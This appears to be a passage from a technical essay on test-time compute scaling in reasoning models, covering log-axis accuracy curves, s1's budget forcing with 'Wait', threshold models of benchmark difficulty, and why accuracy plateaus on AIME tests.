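Because accuracy is in the exponent, each further point multiplies the number of tokens needed by the same factor, 2^(1/b). On the line for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ten more points always take 2.26 times as many tokens. Going from 22% to 32% takes about 1,800 extra tokens per problem, while going from 48% to 58% takes about 15,000. On GPQA, where the slope b is 2.5, ten more points would take about 17 times as many tokens.

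*Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Ord's essay for the research organization Forethought, centers on how to read these charts. When the horizontal axis is logarithmic, a straight line means that compute must grow exponentially for constant gains, though it can look like proportional progress. On an ordinary axis, the points that use the most compute would run off the side of the page. Ord adds that exponential growth in compute is expected from brute force, the repeated use of a basic method until something works.

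Ord's essay compares o1's curve with those in *Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 study in which Brown and colleagues ran models up to thousands of times on the same problem and kept the best solution. On logarithmic axes, their curves also look fairly straight between about 20% and 80%. Since o1's curve looks similar over that range, we cannot tell from its shape whether o1 was reasoning more deeply or doing something equivalent to trying again and again. Ord guessed that o1 did better than brute force, since otherwise it would probably not have taken so long to develop, but he found little support for this in the data OpenAI had released.

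The arithmetic and the point about shape are both right. But the exponential growth in thinking is weaker evidence of brute force than it first appears, because careful work can show the same pattern. Ord says so too, and his essay includes a chart from the AI evaluation group METR that illustrates it. The chart plots scores on machine-learning research tasks against a logarithmic time budget for human experts and language models, and the human curve is steeper. Ord therefore looks for progress in a steeper slope or a higher plateau. Shifting the line to the left matters less, since it only reduces the budget needed for each score by a constant factor. In the later paper on reinforcement learning, he estimates from charts without printed values that o3 needed about a third as many tokens as o1 for the same score. At 9 points per doubling, that reduction adds about 14 points at a fixed budget,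 a considerable improvement for a user even though the slope stays the same.

### Longer chains against repeated attempts

Ord asked the labs to plot the results of brute force beside their own curves. OpenAI had published part of that comparison: its AIME 2024 scores for a single attempt and for a vote over 64 attempts. The vote uses about 64 times as many tokens as a single attempt, or six doublings.

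| Model | One attempt | Vote over 64 | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% | 0.7 |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% | 2.0 |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% | 1.5 |

The 8 or 9 points per doubling on o1's thinking curve are much larger than these gains from voting. At 74.4%, o1 had limited room to improve, but o1-preview started in the middle of the scale, with more room, and still gained only 2 points per doubling from voting. That figure is an average over six doublings, and a vote usually gains most from its first few samples, but the gains would have to be very uneven to explain a fourfold difference.

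With thinking on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet used 26,990 tokens per problem, about as many as 19 attempts with thinking off. One long chain raised its score by 36 points, three times the largest gain from 64 votes in OpenAI's table. The models and tests are different, so the ratio is rough, but longer thinking was clearly the better use of tokens for someone who has to submit a single answer.

Results for individual problems are consistent with this. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) sampled 128 responses to each question of AIME 2025 and compared average length with the share correct. Its method, Delethink, trains a model to think in chunks and carry only a short piece of text from one chunk to the next, which allowed chains of up to 128,000 tokens. With very long chains, models reliably solved several questions that they rarely solved with shorter ones. A vote over short chains would probably have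 failed on those questions, because the correct answer would have been too rare to win. But the paper compares Delethink with a conventionally trained model, so the difference in training may account for some of the improvement.

None of this quite answers Ord's challenge, because *Large Language Monkeys* counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct, which is much more generous than a vote. If a model gets a problem right 5% of the time, 64 attempts will include at least one correct answer 96% of the time, but the vote will go to any wrong answer that turns up more often. With a perfect checker, accuracy from repeated sampling could therefore climb as steeply as o1's did, or more steeply. Such a checker is available to everyone in programming with good tests and in mathematics with computer-checked proofs, but on the AIME it requires the answer key. Where a checker is available,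 a single long chain may have a much smaller advantage over many short ones than OpenAI's voting figures suggest.

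## Budget forcing: cutting thought short and making it go on

OpenAI's o1 chart shows accuracy rising with thinking, but OpenAI did not explain how it varied the amount of thinking. In January 2025, Muennighoff and colleagues published s1, an attempt to reproduce that rise with the simplest method they could find, and released the model, data and code. Their method, budget forcing, can stop a chain of thought early or make it continue after the model has tried to stop. Researchers can use it to measure how much accuracy the model loses when it has to answer too soon, and to test whether more thinking helps once the model is ready to answer.

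### How s1 works

Muennighoff and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the conventional model that scored 26.7% on AIME 2024. They collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources, including AIME problems from 1983 to 2021, and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking write a chain of thought and a solution for each. They then dropped badly formatted examples and every question that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct or a smaller Qwen model could solve, which left 24,496. From these, they repeatedly picked a subject at random and then a question within it, favoring long chains of thought, until they had 1,000 examples.

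Fine-tuning the model to imitate these examples took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. The resulting model, s1, scored 50.0% on AIME 2024 with no control over how long it thought, 23 points above the original model. It presumably also learned when to stop thinking by imitating Gemini's chains.

To cut s1's thinking short, a program appends the end-of-thinking marker and the words "Final Answer:" once the thinking reaches a chosen length. To extend it, the program blocks the marker when s1 would otherwise generate it and adds the word "Wait" instead. The model continues from there, and the program can repeat this the next time the model would stop.

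In one published example, the question is how many times the letter r occurs in "raspberry". s1 goes through the letters, counts two and would have stopped there. After "Wait" is added, it rereads the question, counts again and gets three. The developer Simon Willison noted on his blog that Theia Vogel had described the same trick a few weeks earlier.

### Control, scaling and performance

To compare budget forcing with other ways of setting the length, Muennighoff and colleagues defined three measures. Let A be a set of test runs with different amounts of thinking, |A| the number of runs, a the thinking tokens used in one of them and f(a) its accuracy. Then

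control = (number of runs with a_min ≤ a ≤ a_max) / |A|

scaling = average of ( f(b) − f(a) ) / ( b − a ) over all pairs of runs with b > a

performance = the largest f(a)

Control is the share of runs that stay within the tester's limits on thinking length, which usually include only a maximum. Scaling is the average slope of accuracy against thinking length, and performance is the highest accuracy at any length.

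The formula for scaling divides by a number of tokens, which would give tiny values. The published values fit only if a and b are base-2 logarithms of the token counts. For example, s1 scored 30.0% using 8,033 tokens when prompted to think briefly, and 36.7% using 9,651 when prompted to think at length. The accuracy gain is 6.7 percentage points over 0.265 doublings in length, and 6.7 / 0.265 is about 25, the value in the paper. Scaling is therefore the accuracy gain per doubling of tokens, averaged over pairs of runs.

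| Method | Control | Scaling | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget forcing | 100% | 15 | 56.7% |
| Token limit in the prompt | 40% | −24 | 40.0% |
| Token limit in the prompt, plus forced stop | 100% | 13 | 40.0% |
| Step limit in the prompt | 60% | 3 | 36.7% |
| Prompt for short or long thinking | 50% | 25 | 36.7% |

Prompts controlled the length of s1's thinking poorly. The model could not reliably count its own tokens, so it overran most of the token limits. A step was supposed to be about 100 tokens, but when the prompt allowed fewer steps, the model wrote longer ones, and the total hardly changed. When prompted to think briefly, s1 used 8,033 tokens, more than the 6,109 to 6,984 it used, depending on the run, with no instruction about length. It scored at most 40% with any of these prompts, compared with 50% without them.

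The scaling column needs more caution than the other two. Every pair of runs counts equally, so two runs of almost the same length can produce a huge slope in either direction from one or two problems. The highest value in the table, 25, comes from two problems and about a quarter of a doubling. The −24 for token limits probably has a similar cause, since a prompt that barely changes the length leaves little but noise to divide. (Rejection sampling, which redraws whole chains until one fits the budget, also gave a negative slope.)

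Adding a forced stop to the token-limit prompt changed the slope from −24 to 13 but left the best score at 40.0%. That curve rose because reasoning chains were cut off, which may also be why s1's own curve rises.

### Two more problems out of thirty

Without forcing, s1 solved 15 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, or 50%. After two forced continuations it solved 16, or 53.3%, and its best score was 17, or 56.7%. By six continuations, accuracy had leveled off. Muennighoff and colleagues describe the rise from 50% to 57% as extrapolating beyond what s1 can do without intervention, and they kept that description when the paper appeared at a conference in November 2025.

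The scores are accurate, but the gain comes from just two more problems solved. If only two answers changed, and each change was as likely to hurt the score as to help it, both would help by chance one time in four. The 56.7% is also the highest score among several settings, and choosing the highest favors lucky runs. Even with random sampling switched off, s1's scores can vary between runs, because a tiny rounding difference can change one token and then everything after it.

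Forcing also added very little thinking. The runs that scored 56.7% averaged 7,320 thinking tokens, 5% to 20% more than s1 used without forcing. Based on the published totals, each continuation added at most about 300 tokens. The increase in length is too small to measure a slope, since dividing the accuracy gain by it gives anywhere from 26 to 98 points per doubling.

Two things limit how far the program can extend s1's thinking. If it blocks the marker too often, s1 can get stuck repeating itself. The thinking also has to fit in the context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once, which is 32,768 tokens for s1.

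The choice of word seemed to matter slightly. With two continuations, "Wait" raised the AIME score from 50.0% to 53.3%, a difference of one problem, while "Hmm", "Alternatively" and no added word left it unchanged. The larger MATH-500 test gives somewhat better evidence that the model needs some kind of prompt to continue. Blocking the marker without adding a word lowered that score from 93.0% to 90.2%, while "Wait" and "Hmm" did not change it.

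### Cutting produces most of the slope

Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, tested cutting and extending separately on AIME 2024. For cutting, Wu used s1's published outputs at limits from 500 to 8,000 tokens and ran DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (which s1 was built from) at limits suited to their usual length. Adding a hint at the end did not get these models to stop reasoning, so Wu changed the system prompt to demand an immediate answer. Wu left a fifth model, r1-distill-Qwen-32B, out of this part because it did not follow even that instruction.

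All four curves rose with the limit, even though the two Qwen models had no training on long chains of thought and the smaller one scored poorly at every length. A curve that rises with the limit is therefore no evidence that a model has learned to use longer thinking.

Wu's explanation is that problems need solutions of different lengths, so each lower limit cuts off a few more solutions. The Qwen models started losing correct answers once the limit was about 100 tokens below what they needed. s1 could still answer some problems correctly with only a third of its original output. Wu attributes this to redundancy in long chains, which often reach the answer early and then check it or solve the problem again.

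This mechanism can produce a nearly straight line on a logarithmic axis. Suppose a model can solve half the problems, and these require between 500 and 8,000 tokens, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. That range is four doublings, so each doubling of the limit lets the model solve another eighth of all the problems, or 12.5 points. The published slope for s1 is 15.

It is possible to divide s1's curve at the length where the model stops by itself.

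| Part of the curve | Thinking tokens | Doublings | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting | 500 to about 6,100–7,000 | 3.6 to 3.8 | At most 50 |
| Extending | About 6,100–7,000 to 7,320 | 0.07 to 0.26 | 6.7 |

The 50-point figure depends on accuracy falling to zero at 500 tokens. Even if accuracy falls only to 10%, cutting accounts for six times as many points as extending, so Wu is right that the slope comes mostly from cutting.

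Wu also contrasts s1 with models such as DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which became more accurate as it learned through reinforcement learning to think longer. In Wu's view, longer thinking takes those models beyond their earlier accuracy, while a forced limit only holds a model below the accuracy it already had. But each point on the R1-Zero curve comes from a different stage of training, so part of the rise would come from better reasoning at any given length. The curve does not show that the finished model would gain from more thinking. OpenAI also did not say how it shortened o1's thinking for its chart. If it used a forced limit, o1's line would have the same explanation as s1's.

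### What "Wait" changes

Wu tested the effect of extending s1's thinking with up to seven rounds of "Wait". Accuracy stayed fairly steady until the fourth round, when it rose, and then fell at the fifth. Even during the steady period, the results on two problems kept changing. After one "Wait" s1 solved only one of them, and after two it solved only the other. Choosing the best round to stop at would require the answer key, which an ordinary user doesn't have.

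Wu then gave four other models two rounds of "Wait" and averaged over three runs, or two for DeepSeek-V3.

| Model | Initial accuracy | After one "Wait" | After two | Answers unchanged by the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 98.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 13.3% | 14.4% | 15.6% | 87.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 15.6% | 16.7% | 18.9% | 82.0% |
| r1-distill-Qwen-32B | 77.8% | 77.8% | 77.8% | 97.8% |

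The largest gain was three more correct attempts out of 90, for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. The only reasoning model of the four, r1-distill-Qwen-32B, changed one answer in 90 after the first "Wait" and two after the second, and its accuracy stayed the same. After the second "Wait", DeepSeek-V3 repeated its previous response word for word 87% of the time and r1-distill-Qwen-32B 56% of the time, sometimes after writing that it would check the solution again.

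Wu tried to break the repetition by raising the temperature to about 2. The responses varied more, but three of the four models became less accurate, and r1-distill-Qwen-32B still kept its answer 97% of the time.

Wu let each of these four models finish its response, then added "Wait" and sent back the whole conversation, whereas Muennighoff and colleagues intervened before s1 had left its thinking phase. A model that has already presented a complete solution may be less likely to reconsider it, so Wu's figures could understate the effect of forcing within a chain of thought. *Does Thinking More Always Help?*, presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, found a more harmful pattern, in which accuracy first improves and then declines as prompts like "Wait" extend the thinking.

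### Do models stop too early?

Better training examples helped s1 much more than "Wait" did. Its successor, s1.1, was trained on reasoning chains that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for the same 1,000 questions. According to the s1 project's model card on Hugging Face, both models score 56.7% on AIME 2024 with up to four rounds of "Wait". On the first AIME of 2025, s1 scores 26.7% (4 of 15 problems) and s1.1 scores 60.0% (9 of 15). Both models used budget forcing, so the difference comes from the examples.

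"Wait" might also be a poor way to make a model continue. In *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling*, Ringel, Tolochinsky and Romano (2025) trained a replacement by adding a new token to the vocabulary of three small reasoning models. They used reinforcement learning to adjust only the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. The embedding started as a copy of the one for "Wait", and training rewarded correct, properly formatted answers to 40,000 mathematics questions.

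The AIME results come from 64 sampled answers per problem, many more than in the s1 experiments. The table shows AIME 2024 results for the 7B model (7 billion parameters), a small Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

| Method | Limit of 8,192 tokens | Limit of 9,216 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No forced continuation | 44.9% | 46.1% |
| "Wait", up to three times | 46.5% | 47.2% |
| Learned token, once | 46.2% | 46.3% |
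| Learned token, up to three times | 45.6% | 46.8% |

Each score has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so none of the differences within a column is statistically convincing. The learned token did no better than the ordinary word. Raising the limit by 1,024 tokens without forcing added 1.2 points, about as much as forcing did at the lower limit.

The low token limits may hide some of the effect of forced continuation, which can only help a chain that would otherwise end before the limit. Ringel and colleagues found that their smallest model's AIME answers were already long under every method. The 7B model put a final answer in the required box only 71% to 73% of the time on AIME 2024, compared with 97% on MATH-500, so many of its AIME chains probably ran out of tokens before a continuation could be forced.

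Forcing worked much better on easier problems, where chains are short and leave room to continue. On a corrected version of GSM8K, the learned token raised the 7B model's accuracy from 88.8% to 94.9%, and "Wait" raised it to 91.7%. Some gains of this kind can come from formatting. When Ringel and colleagues graded the smallest model's answers with a simple text search, the learned token seemed to add almost 15 points on GSM8K. With a second grader that recognized correct answers in the wrong format, the gain was under 6 points.

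The clearest exception on the AIME is an 8B model based on Meta's Llama. The learned token raised its AIME 2024 score from 35.7% to between 41% and 42%, well outside the sampling error, and "Wait" raised it to about 38%. But on AIME 2025, the learned token added only about one point to a score of 29.3%. The model's GSM8K score also rose from 78.4% to 93.8%, so it had apparently been stopping too early, or making avoidable mistakes, on questions it could easily solve.

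A model therefore learns when to stop from its training, and it can stop too early. On AIME problems, though, most of these models stop at about the length where simply continuing no longer measurably raises accuracy. Many chains continue after the answer is settled, which is why s1 can still be right when much of a chain is cut.

Adding "Wait" tests a narrow kind of extra thinking, because the model has already settled on an answer when the word prompts it to reconsider. A model that knew from the start that it had ten times the budget might try several approaches or check more cases before settling on anything, and forcing can't show how well that would work. Forcing is also impractical for long runs. At 300 tokens per continuation, s1 would fill its context window after about 90 continuations, and an hour of thinking at 100 tokens per second would take more than a thousand.

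## Why the curves flatten

Many accuracy curves flatten well before they reach 100%. A plateau can have four causes. The test may have no unsolved problems left. The model may stop thinking before it uses its full budget, however large that budget is. A context or output limit may cut its reasoning short. Or the remaining problems may be too hard for the model at every length tested. All four produce a flat line on a chart of average accuracy, so other measurements are needed to tell them apart.

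| Cause | Observation that would identify it | What would raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| Exhausted test | Accuracy near 100%, while the same model still gains from thinking on a harder test | Nothing on this test |
| Early stopping | Tokens used stay the same as the budget grows, and few chains come near the limit | Making the model continue, or sampling again |
| Binding limit | Many failed chains end at the limit without an answer | A higher limit |
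| Problems out of reach | Chains get longer and finish below the limit, but the same problems fail in every attempt | A better model, or perhaps a far larger budget |

Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy on AIME 2025 stayed at 93.3% whether its limit was 16K or 256K tokens. This is consistent with the model finishing before it reached the limit, since it used about 8,300 tokens in both cases. Qwen3-Next-80B ran out of tokens under small limits, which lowered its scores, and the low scores disappeared when the limit rose.

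Causes can also overlap. If a model stops early on a problem that it could never solve, making it continue won't help. That may partly explain why s1's accuracy leveled off even while a program kept it from stopping. When a model fails a problem at every budget tested, no measurement within that range can show whether it would solve the problem with twice the longest budget or never solve it.

### Building the curve from single problems

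Wu's explanation of s1's slope, that problems need solutions of different lengths, can be turned into a general formula. Suppose each problem has a threshold, a number of thinking tokens at which the model begins to solve it. Below the threshold the model always fails, and above it the model always succeeds. If τᵢ is the threshold of problem i and the test has n problems, then

A(T) = (number of problems with τᵢ ≤ T) / n

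Accuracy at a budget of T tokens is the share of problems with thresholds below T. Doubling the budget raises accuracy by the share of problems with thresholds between T and 2T.

In a hypothetical test of 30 problems, accuracy on 24 of them jumps from 0% to 100% once the thinking budget reaches a threshold, which differs by problem. These thresholds are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. That range spans six doublings, so each doubling passes four thresholds and adds 4/30, or 13.3 percentage points. Overall accuracy therefore climbs in a straight line on a logarithmic axis, entirely because of how the thresholds are spaced. It reaches 80% at 64,000 tokens and stays there because the other six problems are out of reach.

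The spacing has to be even on the logarithmic scale. If the 24 thresholds were evenly spaced on a linear scale, about 12 would fall between 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, so the last doubling would add 40 points and the first only about one.

The slope therefore depends on the mix of problems as well as on the model. If 24 of the test's problems had thresholds between 4,000 and 16,000 tokens, the same model would gain 40 points per doubling over that range and nothing outside it. Replacing half of the original 24 problems with ones that the model can solve in under 1,000 tokens would make the curve start at 40% and rise by only 6.7 points per doubling. A better model that needed half as many tokens for every problem would have the same slope as the original model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's shallow slope on GPQA may likewise mean that few GPQA questions have thresholds in the range that Epoch AI tested.

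There is some direct evidence that a model needs a minimum number of tokens to solve a given problem. In *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, Lee, Che and Peng (2025) gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other conventional models the same mathematics questions under 31 instructions, such as to use only numbers or to stay within a word limit. On one MATH-500 problem, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right when it wrote more than about 53 tokens and wrong when it wrote fewer, with two exceptions among the 31 attempts. For each model and question, Lee and colleagues then chose the token threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, setting it to infinity where that fitted best, such as when every attempt failed. These thresholds correctly classified 90% to 97% of outcomes, depending on the model and test.

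That figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the thresholds were fitted to the same outcomes they classify. If a model answers a question correctly under 28 of the 31 instructions, a threshold of zero already classifies 90% of the outcomes correctly. The responses were also short, averaging a few hundred tokens when the models reasoned normally, and none of the models was a reasoning model. A threshold per problem is a reasonable first approximation, but this experiment can't show how sharp the thresholds are in chains of 10,000 tokens or more.

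### Gradual thresholds and repeated attempts

Because a model draws its tokens at random, it probably doesn't go from always failing a problem to always solving it at one exact length. Suppose instead that its chance of solving each of the 24 problems follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve, rising from 10% to 90% over two doublings of length around the threshold. The middle of the average curve is then almost the same as it was with sharp thresholds.

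| Thinking tokens | Accuracy with sharp thresholds | Accuracy with gradual thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0% | 4.2% |
| 2,000 | 13.3% | 14.0% |
| 4,000 | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| 8,000 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 16,000 | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| 32,000 | 66.7% | 66.0% |
| 64,000 | 80.0% | 75.8% |
| 128,000 | 80.0% | 79.4% |

Only the corners of the curve become rounder. Doubling the budget from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens now adds 3.6 points, or about one problem in 30, so a tester would probably call it a plateau even though accuracy is still rising. The average curve is also almost no help in judging how sharp the thresholds are, which requires many attempts at each problem at every budget.

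Repeated sampling has the same structure. If a model solves a problem with probability p in one attempt, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds reaches 10% after about 10 attempts, 50% after 69 and 90% after 229. For any small per-attempt chance p, it reaches 50% after about 0.7/p attempts, and going from 10% to 90% takes about 22 times as many attempts, or four and a half doublings. Each problem therefore has a gradual threshold in attempts, as it does in tokens.

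Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, asked why the average over many problems looks so different from the curve for one. On any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially. But on whole benchmarks, the data from *Large Language Monkeys* follow a power law:

−log(average success rate) ≈ a k⁻ᵇ

When the success rate is high, the left side is roughly the share of problems still unsolved. If b is 0.5, four times as many attempts would halve that share, which is much slower than exponential decay. On 128 MATH problems, Schaeffer and colleagues found that improvement was exponential on each problem but followed a power law on average. The difference comes from a small group of problems with very low success rates, which make up more and more of the remaining failures as the easier problems are solved.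 Schaeffer and colleagues also proved that, under some technical conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b only if the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1).

Accuracy rises in a straight line on a logarithmic axis only if difficulty is spread differently. If the logarithm of p, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, is spread evenly between a lower and an upper limit, each doubling of attempts solves about the same additional share of problems through the middle of the range. Once there are enough attempts that even the hardest problem is likely to be solved, the unsolved share falls faster than any power law. The shape of the curve's end therefore depends on the few hardest problems, and a 30-problem test has very few of those.

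Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that the spread of difficulty comes partly from design, because people who build benchmarks want problems that are neither all easy nor all hard. They add that researchers may be more likely to study benchmarks that show a neat pattern. The first explanation fits the AIME well, since its 15 questions generally get harder from first to last. A committee that wants to separate good students from very good ones has a reason to spread out the difficulty, and this spread could produce a fairly straight curve for a model even if nothing about its reasoning is logarithmic.

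Longer thinking is only partly like making more independent attempts. Repeated independent attempts will eventually solve any problem where the chance of success per attempt, p, is above zero, but a single chain of thought that has settled on a wrong answer may never reach the right one. Accuracy can therefore level off with longer thinking, even on problems that another attempt would solve.

### Eight models on AIME 2026

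In October 2026, *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* reported the most useful results for comparing these causes on a recent contest. Eight models attempted each of the 30 AIME 2026 problems ten times at every effort level tested, with an output limit of 128,000 tokens. The table gives accuracy in percent, with 95% intervals in brackets. The last column shows maximum effort, except for the GPT and Claude models, where it shows extra-high effort because their maximum setting was too expensive to test.

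| Model | Low | Medium | High | Highest tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.7 [90, 100] | 97.7 [95, 100] | 99.7 [99, 100] | 99.7 [99, 100] |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.7 [81, 96] | 91.3 [82, 98] | 92.3 [86, 98] | 97.0 [94, 99] |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7 [65, 85] | 85.3 [75, 94] | 94.7 [89, 99] | 96.7 [93, 99] |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.3 [60, 83] | 86.3 [78, 93] | 96.7 [92, 99] | 97.3 [92, 100] |
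| GLM-5.2 | not offered | not offered | 86.3 [76, 95] | 90.7 [81, 98] |
| Inkling | 77.7 [67, 87] | 90.7 [81, 98] | 93.7 [86, 99] | 94.3 [86, 100] |
| Kimi K3 | 65.7 [54, 76] | not offered | 89.0 [84, 93] | 90.7 [85, 95] |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96.3 [90, 100] | not offered | 97.3 [95, 99] | 95.3 [92, 98] |

The intervals come from resampling the 30 problems while keeping each problem's ten attempts together, so they include the chance variation from which problems the committee chose. Each model was tested on the same problems at every thinking budget, so overlapping intervals do not rule out a real difference between two budgets.

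GPT-5.6 Sol's curve flattens because the model had almost reached the maximum score. At high effort it got 299 of 300 attempts right, so more thinking could have added at most one correct answer. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the same model rose from 76.4% at low effort to 85.4% at high effort, which suggests that extra effort still helped where there was room for improvement. Harder mathematics tests also leave room for improvement. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a larger relative of the Flash model in the table, scored 95.2% on the February 2026 HMMT problems at maximum effort but only 38.3% on Apex, a set of much harder contest problems.

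GLM-5.2 rose from 86.3% to 90.7%, or from 259 correct attempts to 272. The intervals are so wide that the rise could be a real gain or mostly luck. The model still had room to improve, since 28 attempts failed at maximum effort. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 have the same top score, but GLM-5.2's interval is 17 points wide and Kimi K3's is 10. Because the intervals come from resampling problems, GLM-5.2's failures must be concentrated in fewer problems than Kimi K3's.

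Another result suggests that the problems GLM-5.2 failed are within its reach, although concentrated failures usually suggest otherwise. The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons* gives the model's score on AIME 2026 as 99.2%. The developer's evaluation notes, in Hugging Face's *GLM 5.2 FP8*, describe a limit of 163,840 tokens, a different prompt and another language model as the grader. The October study used a program that looked for the answer in a required box. Of the four causes, a binding limit fits GLM-5.2 best, because the hardest problems tend to need the longest chains. It probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the higher limit is only 28% above 128,000 tokens, and 8 or 9% of all attempts would have to finish correctly between the two limits. Differences in grading, prompting or hosting are just as plausible. Knowing the share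 of attempts that reached the limit would help to show which explanation is right.

DeepSeek V4 Flash fell from 97.3% at high effort to 95.3% at maximum, a difference of six attempts in 300. The intervals overlap, and the model was already close to a perfect score at low effort, so the simplest explanation is that accuracy had reached its ceiling and the drop is noise. But the drop could also have come from responses being cut off at the study's token limit. That limit was about a third of the 384K-token context window DeepSeek uses in its own evaluations at maximum effort. At high effort, DeepSeek uses 128K.

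Average answer lengths don't settle whether truncation caused the drop. For the later DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, *Exstill* (Wei et al., 2026) cites an average of 4,600 tokens per AIME 2026 answer at an effort of 25 and 11,400 at an effort of 100. Both averages are far below 128,000 tokens, but six runaway chains of that length would add only 2,560 tokens to an average over 300 attempts. A low average could therefore still include enough truncated chains to cause the whole drop.

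GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy rose only 2.6 points from low to high effort, reaching 92%, and then rose 4.7 more at extra-high. A tester who stopped at high effort could easily have mistaken the slow stretch for a plateau.

Training can also cause a plateau across effort levels. DeepSeek trained a separate version of its model for each level, with different length penalties and context windows, and then merged what they had learned into one model. At maximum effort, DeepSeek also adds an instruction to be very thorough and check every edge case. Moonshot AI penalized Kimi K3 during training for exceeding a token budget set for each problem. If two neighboring levels of such a model produce chains of similar length, accuracy will hardly change between them, and the curve will be flat there because of where the developer set the levels.

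### Problems on which the model stops early

Moon's test of Claude Sonnet 5 on AIME 2026 is a clear example of early stopping. Moon made five calls per problem with effort explicitly set to high and five with no effort setting, which defaults to high according to Anthropic's documentation. Accuracy was 92.7% with the explicit setting and 91.3% without it. Among calls that used any thinking, the medians were 3,359 and 3,134 tokens, respectively. No call reached the 64,000-token limit, so a higher limit would not have corrected any of the wrong answers.

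On question 11, all five calls without an effort setting gave the same wrong answer, at $0.000648 each. With the explicit setting, there were more cheap wrong answers, but one call found the correct answer. It cost $0.39, about 600 times as much. Sonnet 5 could solve the problem when it thought at length, but it usually answered almost at once. Making it think longer or asking again would probably have helped more than a larger budget. Moon picked this question after seeing the results, so it shows that such failures happen but not how common they are.

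Models can also think less as problems get harder. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), three older reasoning models solved puzzles of adjustable complexity. They used more thinking tokens as complexity increased, up to a point, and then used fewer, although they were well below their token limits. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) reports a similar decline on mathematics problems at four levels of difficulty. From the easiest level to the hardest, average output on failed attempts fell from 79,100 to 54,800 tokens for DeepSeek V4 Pro, from 101,700 to 73,900 for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 31,300 to 19,900 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Kimi K2.6, however, used slightly more tokens at the hardest level than at the easiest when all attempts are counted.

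On hard problems, the models also switched strategies more often per thousand tokens, which the paper interprets as abandoning each line of reasoning sooner. That seems plausible, but it doesn't show whether they would have solved more problems by persisting. They almost never solved problems above the easiest level, so they may have failed the hard ones anyway. Question 11 is more informative, because one long run solved it and the short runs did not.

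### Saturation, and chains that never finish

A chain can also fail to stop. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence*, published in July 2026, tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 200 problems each from GSM8K, MATH-500 and the AIME papers from 1983 to 2024. The researchers forced the model to stop thinking at budgets from 256 to 4,096 tokens, and also let it run freely up to 10,000 tokens.

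On GSM8K and MATH-500, a budget of 256 tokens reached 95% of the accuracy without forcing. The paper concludes that further thinking brings no measurable benefit on such problems, but there are two reasons to doubt this. The budget did not cover the visible answer, so the model could continue working there. Accuracy without forcing was also only 74.0% on GSM8K and 62.5% on MATH-500, which is strange because the same model got 96.5% of its finished chains right on AIME, where the problems are harder. The grading program may have missed correct answers, particularly on MATH-500, where an answer can be a formula with several valid forms. If it did so at every budget, the curve would flatten well below the model's real ability.

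The AIME results split sharply in two.

| AIME chains without forcing | Number | Average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished | 113 | about 4,100 | 96.5% |
| Still thinking at 10,000 tokens | 87 | 10,000 | 11.5% |

Overall accuracy was 59.5%. Unfinished chains were 43.5% of the attempts but used about 65% of the tokens. The split was most extreme on the last five questions of each exam, where all 18 finished chains were correct and all 41 unfinished ones were wrong. To check that the model had not memorized old problems, the researchers ran it on AIME 2025, which appeared after its training data ended. It finished 11 of the 30 problems, all correctly, and got none of the other 19 right.

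Almost every failure ended at the 10,000-token ceiling, so the ceiling appears to have limited accuracy. The paper argues that more tokens would not help, because the unfinished chains loop and show no sign of approaching an answer. The experiment can't confirm this, because the ceiling is less than a third of the 32,768 tokens that researchers normally allow open reasoning models, and some AIME problems may need chains of a length between the two. The paper acknowledges that a higher ceiling might have let some chains finish.

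Greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most likely next token, may also have caused some of the loops. DeepSeek advises against using it with these models because it can make them repeat themselves. When the researchers ran the 200 problems again with the same method, 124 chains finished instead of 113, so the same problem can produce a chain that finishes in one run but not in another. The paper attributes the difference to sampling variability, but greedy decoding involves no sampling, so the cause was probably rounding differences of the kind that affect s1.

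The second run also weakens the idea that finishing a chain leads to a correct answer. Although 11 more chains finished, correct answers fell from 119 to 117 because more of the finished chains were wrong. Many unfinished chains may therefore be on problems the model would get wrong anyway, where a higher limit would only make it use more tokens before failing.

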